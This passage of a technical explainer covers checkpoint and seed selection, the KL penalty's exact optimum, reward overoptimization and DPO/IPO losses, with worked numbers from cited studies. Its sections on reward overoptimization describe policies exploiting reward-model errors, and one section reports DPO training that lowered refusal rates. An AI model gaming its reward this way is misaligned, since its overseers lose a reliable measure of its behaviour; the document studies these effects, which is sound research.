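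Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. After one epoch, the Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit, against 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Repetition seems to have taught the model to end its reasoning. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning the form of the reasoning more than its content. Kopiczko and colleagues did not find the cause. They measured only accuracy, but the number of epochs can also affect how safely a fine-tuned model behaves.

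In pre-training, repeating text is more of a last resort. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that training for up to four epochs on the same text was nearly as good as using fresh text, but that the gains shrank rapidly after that. In their formula, the loss falls indefinitely as epochs increase, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that it eventually rises. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens to make the shortage of text the main problem.

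How many epochs were too many depended on other settings. When Kim and colleagues tuned these settings together, the best runs used 8 or 16 epochs, and the larger models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay, the shrinking of weights that AdamW applies at each step. When the team planned to average the predictions of many models, they got better results by training each one for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model.

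### Where one stage stops, the next one starts

A checkpoint that looks best at the end of one stage can be a poor start for the next. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. More pre-training always gave a better model before fine-tuning, but after it, the model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. On general benchmarks, it only matched the one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

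The public checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate when they were saved. To rule this out as the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models, of up to 90 million weights, for different lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model, the models that had trained for longer were damaged more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged those models more. A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning reduced the damage, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well.

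The effect did not appear in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It is not known whether it would appear in larger models trained for longer. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights, first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning on maths problems. In one case, a model fine-tuned for eight epochs scored better than one fine-tuned for two, but was visibly worse after reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final result. Validation loss is a poor guide to which fine-tuned model is best, but it was a useful guide to how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning. The more it had risen during fine-tuning, the less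 the model gained.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs on a 30-billion-weight model, started from its fine-tuning checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, while epoch 8 was a workable starting point. The epoch 16 checkpoint had solved more problems on the first try than the epoch 8 checkpoint, so a team that looked only at that score would have chosen epoch 16.

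### Choosing among checkpoints

Once training has produced several candidates, developers choose one by some score V, which might be validation loss, benchmark accuracy or a reward model's rating:

released weights = the candidate with the highest V

Choosing a checkpoint acts as a second objective after the loss. It is much weaker than training because it can only select from the checkpoints training produced, but it can favor properties that the loss does not measure.

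A project can use different scores to choose checkpoints at different stages. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a set of models that criticize and edit responses. For the model that writes criticism, the team kept the checkpoint with the best validation performance, from step 1,400 of 1,858. For the reward model, they kept the one with the lowest validation loss, from step 80 of 94. They trained the reward model for only one epoch because such models overfit if they train for longer. A final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 47 steps, and the team kept the checkpoint from step 45.

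Similar decisions shape pre-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German model with about 30 billion weights. The team planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens and then on another 5 trillion with a falling learning rate. Because the training curve was still fairly steep at the end, they added 1.58 trillion tokens at a constant low rate. They then trained on a further 0.3 trillion while lowering the rate to zero, but saw no clear improvement on benchmarks, so they discarded the result and did not use it for the released model.

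Choosing among checkpoints is common, but how much the choice matters is less clear. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 14 billion weights. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. However, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points worse than the last one. In 60 of the maths runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 held-out questions beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but its advantage over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point either way.

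The checkpoint that scores best on one set of questions may owe some of its lead to luck, so Chang and colleagues measured accuracy on separate questions. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score and then publishes that score overstates how good the model is.

Selecting a checkpoint worked somewhat better in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which gave AI agents the task of improving a small language model. For one agent, Claude Code, the checkpoint with the best score on a substitute test beat the final checkpoint in all five subjects, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. These gains are averages over three seeds, and in most subjects the scores varied between seeds by about as much.

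### Averaging checkpoints

Developers can also release weights that no training step produced, as the Instella-MoE team did partway through training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. The team reports that the average consistently did better than any of the six.

The toy model with the loss (w − 3)² shows why averaging checkpoints can work. With η = 1, the weight jumped between 0 and 6 forever, but the average of two successive checkpoints is 3, the minimum. In a large network, the jumps come from the random choice of batches as well as the step size, but averaging cancels some of them in the same way. Lowering the learning rate also shrinks the jumps, and the two methods seem partly interchangeable. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training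 of Large Language Models*, found that an average of checkpoints from the constant-rate phase predicts how well the model will perform after the learning rate is lowered.

### Choosing among seeds

A team with several runs can also choose among them, and how much this helps depends on how much the runs differ. The largest public comparison for pre-training is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers. These two runs had sudden spikes in loss during training.

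The individual answers were less stable than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. Two of these models could therefore have nearly the same score and still answer many questions differently. The models are small by today's standards and do no better than chance on the harder tests, so larger models may well agree more.

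In reinforcement learning, recent measurements show modest differences in overall scores between repeated runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight model three times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and got success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. The team states that it evaluated every final checkpoint and did not use test results to choose a seed or checkpoint. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-weight model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-weight model. *ParetoRSI-Gym* reports mostly 1 to 3 points for its small model, but 6.9 points for one agent's results on code.

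These differences can still be larger than the error bars usually reported with a score, which reflect only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as those error bars. Until then, the team had been comparing recipes by differences too small to establish from single runs.

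Choosing the best of several runs turns this variation into an apparent gain. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three runs will on average be 0.85 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5 points. The developer gets a slightly better model if the runs differ in ability, but if they differ only in luck with the test questions, the gain disappears on new questions. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from a published score unless they also know how many runs there were and how the developer chose among them.

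## The KL penalty: its coefficient and its reference model

The usual reinforcement learning objective includes a KL coefficient β and a reference model π_ref, and developers often don't publish the value of either. A few lines of algebra show exactly how they change the optimal policy.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, training maximizes

sum over responses y of π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

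The reward r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)). After this substitution the logarithms combine, and the objective becomes

−β × sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

The product in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the reward, β and the reference. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only best policy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the objective to show that reinforcement learning amounts to minimizing a divergence. In the two-weight example, the penalty λ replaced a line of solutions with a single point. The KL penalty likewise leaves a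 single best policy, although many settings of the weights may still produce it.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The formula then multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the resulting probability for two prompts, which the reference model answers correctly 10% and 0.1% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Optimum, reference 0.1 | Optimum, reference 0.001 |
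|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

With β = 0.2, the best policy is nearly always right on the easier prompt and usually wrong on the harder one, although both prompts have the same reward and coefficient. The best policy is right half the time when the reference model gives the right answer a probability of about exp(−1/β), which is 0.7% for β = 0.2 and 0.0045% for β = 0.1.

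Responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, as Song and Zhu (2026) prove in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. If the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 9% and 1%, the first stays nine times as likely as the second at every value of the penalty coefficient β. Without a penalty, every split between them would earn the same reward.

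If the rewards differ even slightly, the unpenalized optimum puts all the probability on the better response. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse and point out that the resulting policy ignores minority preferences. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the optimum splits the probability 52.5% to 47.5% with β = 0.1, but gives the better response 99.995% with β = 0.001. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward is what drives the collapse. The penalty only counteracts this, so developers have to tune β carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

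### The scale of the reward

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With rewards of 2 and 0 and β = 0.2, the optimum for the easier prompt is 99.96% instead of 94%. If a paper reports β = 1 but not whether its scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, that optimum could be anywhere between 23% and 99.96%.

Some algorithms rescale the reward automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for checkable tasks, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025) works out the consequences in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the difference between a right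 and a wrong answer becomes

1 / √(p(1−p))

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies it by 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, by 3.3 at 10% and by 10 at 1%. The same β therefore gives a KL penalty that is five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the 1% prompt than on the 50% one, and this relative strength changes as the model improves.

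Mroueh also calculates the success rate over repeated rounds of training, assuming that each round reaches its optimum and the reference stays fixed. The rate settles at a value that depends on β and the reference's own success rate, and is always higher than the reference's rate. For β = 1 and a reference rate of 10%, the formula gives 76% after one round and 53% after two, then settles at 45%. With the plain 0/1 reward, the optimum was 23%.

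Errors in the reward also change its scale. Suppose that a checker passes 90% of right answers and, at random, 20% of wrong ones. The average rewards are then 0.9 and 0.2, which differ by 0.7 instead of 1. With β = 0.2, this lowers the optimal rate of right answers on the easier prompt from 94% to 79%. If the checker passed wrong answers more often than right ones, training would make the model worse, and only the penalty would stop it from answering wrongly every time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy checkers, models the penalty as a spring that pulls the log-odds of a wrong answer back toward their value in the reference model, with a force of β times the distance.

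### Choosing the reference model

Developers can measure the KL divergence from the pretrained base model, the supervised model or an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run. Suppose these models give a right answer in the required format with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%, respectively. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives such an answer with a probability of 13% if the reference is the base model, 94% if it is the supervised model and 99.3% if it is the earlier checkpoint.

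The reference model also determines the behavior that the reward does not measure. If the reward depends only on the final number, the optimal policy explains its correct answers in the same way and tone as the reference model does when it is correct. A base model used as the reference would favor the style of web pages, while a supervised model would favor the style of an assistant. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward for that response.

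The reference model does not have to be the model that training starts from. A run could start from the supervised model and penalize divergence from the base model. Of the two models, only the reference affects the optimum, so the starting weights would not matter if a run reached it. Real runs usually stop earlier, so a full description has to name both models.

In published experiments, the reference model is often the model that training starts from. Chen and colleagues, for example, use their initial instruction-tuned model as the reference. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) start from a model with 1.5 billion weights that already writes coherent step-by-step reasoning. They keep the penalty and argue that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. This view is plausible, but they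 do not test it by training from both kinds of model.

A few methods average several reference models. Raheja and Pochhi mention one called MRPO. Saying that a method averages its references does not determine the objective, because there is more than one way to average. Suppose two references give the right answer probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. If developers average the probabilities, the combined reference gives it 5.05%, and the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives it 89%. If they instead split the KL penalty equally between the two references, this is equivalent to using a geometric average, and the optimal policy gives it 61%.

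### Resetting the reference

Some developers replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy during training. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). The second round starts from that policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(K × r(y)/β)

If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, the optimal model after K rounds is the same as after a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/K. Suppose β = 1, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the original reference model is right 10% of the time. The probability of a right answer is then 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two, 0.94 after five and 0.9996 after ten. A statement that gives β but not the number of rounds could therefore describe either a strong penalty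 or a very weak one.

With a fixed reference model, training tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the policy's accumulated divergence from the reference comes to dominate the objective. Later versions of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attribute periodic resets of the reference to ProRL, a method from 2025. At each reset, ProRL makes the current policy the new reference and clears the optimizer's state, such as its running averages of the gradients.

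*Scaling Up RL* shows how much judgment can go into deciding when to reset the reference model. The NVIDIA team used β = 0.0001, trained in eight consecutive stages, and reset the reference when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. Near the end of the first stage, scores on programming problems fell sharply, and a reset with otherwise unchanged settings let them rise again. Two more resets followed in the sixth and seventh stages. If every round had reached its optimum, those three resets alone would have reduced the effective coefficient to 0.000025 or less. The cause of the recovery is hard to identify because each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer's state.

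### Published coefficients

Other developers drop the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* cites several projects that argued for this, including DAPO, a widely used training recipe from 2025. Their reason was that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn long reasoning. The coefficients that recent papers report differ by factors of thousands. The last column of the table gives the reference probability at which a right answer would reach even odds, calculated from the exact solution with a reward difference of 1.

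| Work | β | Reference model | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Zhu | 0.375 | replaced after each of eight rounds | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after eight rounds |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05 | model before reinforcement learning | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | 0.01 | last fine-tuning checkpoint | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 0.001 | – | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
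| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | replaced several times | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ (without resets) |

If training fully optimized the stated loss, these coefficients would hardly restrain the model. With any of them, the model would almost always correctly answer a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a million tries. No run reaches that optimum, because a policy can only learn from answers that it samples. *Scaling Up RL* samples 16 responses per prompt, and at a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of these groups contain no right answer. It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since they provide no training signal.

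For the prompts a model can learn from, the optimum is nearly the same at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.0001. But in the NVIDIA team's comparison, even a coefficient of 0.0001 slowed the loss of variety in the model's responses compared with no penalty. One possible reason is that the reward does not depend on many choices of wording and method, so nothing in the reward opposes even a very weak pull toward the reference model on those choices. The penalty can also become noticeable in a long response. A shift of 0.1 nats per token over 8,000 tokens subtracts 0.08 from the reward even at this coefficient.

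### Reward overoptimization

Developers introduced the penalty mainly because reward models make mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how those mistakes affect training. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

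As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is not the KL coefficient.)

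For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats and returns to its starting value at 148 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the score returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at which it peaks. The best-of-n formula, fitted to data for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models made the gold score fall more slowly, and more training labels also helped.

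Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they compared to early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings for a single algorithm. The result is a reason to doubt that a penalty alone makes an imperfect reward safer, but it doesn't settle how penalties behave in today's much longer runs.

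The fitted formula also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh judgments helps. If developers retrain it k times as the policy trains, the formula predicts an additional gold score of b × d × log k, assuming the constants stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Resetting only the reference model is different, because the policy continues to optimize against the same reward model, with the same mistakes.

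Later theoretical work found that the KL penalty's usefulness depends on how errors in the reward are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as a response's true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and providing no more true value than that model.

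Suppose the error in the reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t² under the reference model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises the average reward by about 10 units, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the reference model. If the errors are above a million, producing them once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. With β = 1, the penalty would be negligible.

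Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings that would score unusually well, but using the best of these in 1% of responses would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03 units. They still doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

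A reward that is always 0 or 1 has no tail, so this particular failure cannot occur with it. For unbounded rewards, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues point out that whether training finds one depends on the run.

### What a fixed reference protects

Developers also use the penalty to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on one task at a time and measured how much their performance fell on others. Runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0 had similar gains on the trained task and similar losses on the others, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Reinforcement learning often keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, in which case the penalty would have little effect.

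In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani and colleagues trained small models on maths and programming and tracked which problems within those tasks the models stopped being able to solve. Without a KL penalty, the share of maths problems that one Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved on a single try rose from 15.5% to 23.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 63.6% to 54.0%.

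They then tried β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On maths, both coefficients limited what the models learned, and the models still forgot more than with replay, a method in which the model also trains on its own earlier correct answers. On programming, the starting models already solved most problems at least once in 64 tries. With the larger coefficient, the trained models could still solve most of those problems within 64 tries, but they learned much less than with replay. At high learning rates, runs without a penalty collapsed on maths, and adding one did not reliably prevent this.

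A fixed reference has this weakness because the formula penalizes only distance from the reference, which lacks the skills that the model acquires during reinforcement learning. Losing such a skill can bring the policy closer to the reference and reduce the penalty. Resetting the reference would protect newer skills but weaken the pull toward the original model. Shen and colleagues' largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights, and they leave larger ones to future work.

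### Why the final divergence is more informative than β

The exact solution describes a policy at its optimum, and the published coefficients are so small that most runs probably stop well before it. A simple model of training shows what β means in that case. Suppose that the reward raises the log-odds of a right answer at a constant rate of 1, while the penalty pulls them back like the spring in *Rate or Fate?*. After training for a time t, the policy is

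π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(s × r(y)), where s = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

At the optimum, s equals 1/β. Before the run reaches the optimum, s is smaller, so a run that stops early has produced the exact optimum for a larger coefficient, 1/s, which is the coefficient in the run's effective objective. The table shows four runs that start from a reference probability of 0.1 and stop at t = 3.

| β | Right answer at the optimum | Right answer at t = 3 | Divergence at t = 3 (nats) | Effective coefficient |
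|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.065 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.690 | 1.001 | 0.334 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 1.004 | 0.333 |

When training stops at t = 3, the run with β = 1 has almost converged, so its coefficient describes the result well. The run with β = 0.1 behaves as if its coefficient were nearly four times as large. Reducing β from 0.001 to zero changes almost nothing, because stopping at t = 3 already acts like a penalty with a coefficient of 1/3. For linear models, stopping early had the same effect as a penalty that shrinks as training time grows.

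In this model, runs with different β also follow the same path away from the reference and differ only in how fast and how far they go. That would explain Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depended only on the distance, but not the higher proxy scores they saw with a penalty.

Song and Zhu observed a similar pattern in a real language model with 9 billion weights. They gave it two artificial tasks in which it chose the next step from a short list, so that they could estimate the probability of every choice by drawing 4,096 responses from each position. They ran eight rounds of training with β = 0.375 and a new reference model each round. The measured probabilities fitted the formula best when the coefficient was 3.04 times its nominal value on the first task and 3.45 times on the second. When they varied β on the first task, the fitted value was close to the nominal one for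 β of 1.5 or more. They attribute the gap at smaller values to too few training steps and samples.

Predicted and measured changes in probability correlated well but not perfectly, at 0.76 on one task and 0.89 on the other. The tasks are also much simpler than ordinary conversation, so the factor of three is specific to this experiment. The direction of the error is likely to be more general, because a run that starts at the reference model and stops before the optimum has moved less than its β would allow.

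β does set an upper limit on the divergence of a policy that has reached the optimum. Such a policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference does, so its divergence can't exceed its gain in reward divided by β. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use this bound in *Style-Debiased DPO*, a paper on direct preference optimization, where β and the reference enter the loss in a different way. For the easier prompt with β = 0.2, the limit is 4.2 nats and the actual divergence 1.96. With β = 0.001 and a 0/1 reward, the limit can be as high as 1,000 nats, which tells a reader very little.

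The final divergence is measured on the policy that training produced, so it remains meaningful for a run that stopped early. A reader needs to know which reference model it was measured against, because after a reset the divergence from the newest reference can be small even if the policy has moved far from the original. The reader also needs to know which prompts the average covers and whether it is per token or per response.

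The KL divergence from the reference model doesn't show what has changed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar gold score. They noted that some changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. The divergence is therefore most useful for comparing runs that share a method and a reference model.

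Some developers choose a target KL divergence and adjust β throughout training to stay near it, a practice that Kwa and colleagues trace to early work on learning from human feedback. The target is then the setting to publish, since β changes during the run.

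## Direct preference optimization: a loss with no finite minimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Taking logarithms of that optimum and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and it cancels when we subtract the reward of the rejected response y_l from that of the preferred response y_w:

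r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β × Δ, where Δ = log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

Putting this difference into the reward-model loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ is how much more, in nats, the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The policy implies a reward difference of βΔ between the two responses, so training doesn't require a separate reward model. A run that starts from the reference model begins with Δ = 0 and a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

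### Why the loss has no finite minimum

If each pair has a single label, the loss falls toward zero as Δ grows but never reaches it. A loss of 0.1 requires a βΔ of about 2.25. At β = 0.1, that is a Δ of 22.5 nats, which makes the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one about six billion times the reference model's odds. At β = 0.5, Δ is 4.5 nats and the odds are about 90 times the reference model's. A loss of 0.01 requires a Δ of 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 9.2 nats at β = 0.5. The coefficient changes how far the model must move to reach a given loss, but increasing Δ lowers the loss at every β.

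*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that if people always prefer one of two responses, the implied reward difference is infinite and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. DPO was derived from a penalized objective meant to keep the policy near the reference, but the optimum of the DPO loss can be infinitely far from it.

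The loss has a finite minimum if the dataset contains conflicting labels for the same pair. If a fraction p of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at βΔ = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.8 this is 1.39, so Δ is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. But a dataset with one label per pair can't contain conflicting labels, and even with three labels per pair, there is a 51% chance at p = 0.8 that all three favor the more popular response.

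Reinforcement learning has the same problem in theory, because the reward-model loss also has no finite minimum when the labels are consistent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its scores finite and allows β to limit how far the trained model moves from the reference model. DPO loses that protection because it skips the reward model. They mention early stopping as one way to reduce the problem.

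A model with one weight shows how much the result depends on when training stops. The weight is the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and plain gradient descent trains it on a single pair with a learning rate of 1.

| Steps | Δ at β = 0.1 (loss) | Δ at β = 0.5 (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 nats (0.50) | 6.3 nats (0.04) |
| 1,000 | 21.8 nats (0.11) | 11.0 nats (0.004) |
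| 10,000 | 45.7 nats (0.01) | 15.6 nats (0.0004) |

After 100 steps, the run with the larger coefficient has moved further from the reference, whereas a larger penalty should keep it closer. The gradient is β × σ(−βΔ), so a larger β makes the first steps bigger but also makes them shrink sooner. Adam would mostly cancel the constant factor β, so the two runs would start at about the same pace. With either optimizer, the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. This also happens on a whole dataset if the network can widen the gap on all the pairs at once.

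### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a repair called identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (Δ − 1 / (2β))²

(The IPO paper uses τ for β.) The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 5 nats for β = 0.1 and 1 nat for β = 0.5, and rises if the gap grows further. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one 99.3% of their combined probability at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 0.5. DPO's loss keeps falling as that share approaches 100% at both values of β.

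The experiments compared both losses on problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. With three responses and consistent labels, DPO learned to always choose the top response at every coefficient tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as the coefficient rose. In a problem with four responses, one response beat each of the others 75% of the time, and a second beat one rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. At a coefficient of 0.1, IPO favored the first response and DPO favored the second.

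*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can meet IPO's fixed target exactly, with zero loss, and still rank a pair wrongly. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 12 nats and the target is a 5-nat shift toward the preferred one, the optimal model still favors the rejected response by 7 nats. Length alone can produce a gap this large, since at one nat per token, a response that is 12 tokens longer is 12 nats less likely.

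The target also depends on which version of IPO a developer uses, even at the same β. A 2024 comparison of direct methods by some of DPO's inventors gives the IPO loss as (βΔ − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β. At β = 0.1, that is 10 nats instead of 5.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Both losses depend only on Δ, the gap between the two responses. Suppose the reference gives each of them a probability of 40% and everything else 20%. One trained policy gives the preferred response 79%, the rejected one 0.79% and everything else about 20%. Another gives these 10%, 0.1% and about 90%, respectively. Both policies have Δ = log 100, or 4.6 nats, and so the same loss, but the second has lowered the preferred response's probability from 40% to 10%.

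Razin, Malladi and colleagues call such a fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They fine-tuned small models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

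Their explanation uses the vectors a model uses to represent words. In a simplified version of training, the update raises the probability of words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

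The same mechanism can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The loss fell, but the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the declines on held-out prompts were similar. Refusing was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

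Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less. Displacement occurred with IPO too, which makes sense because a finite target for the gap doesn't constrain either probability on its own.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

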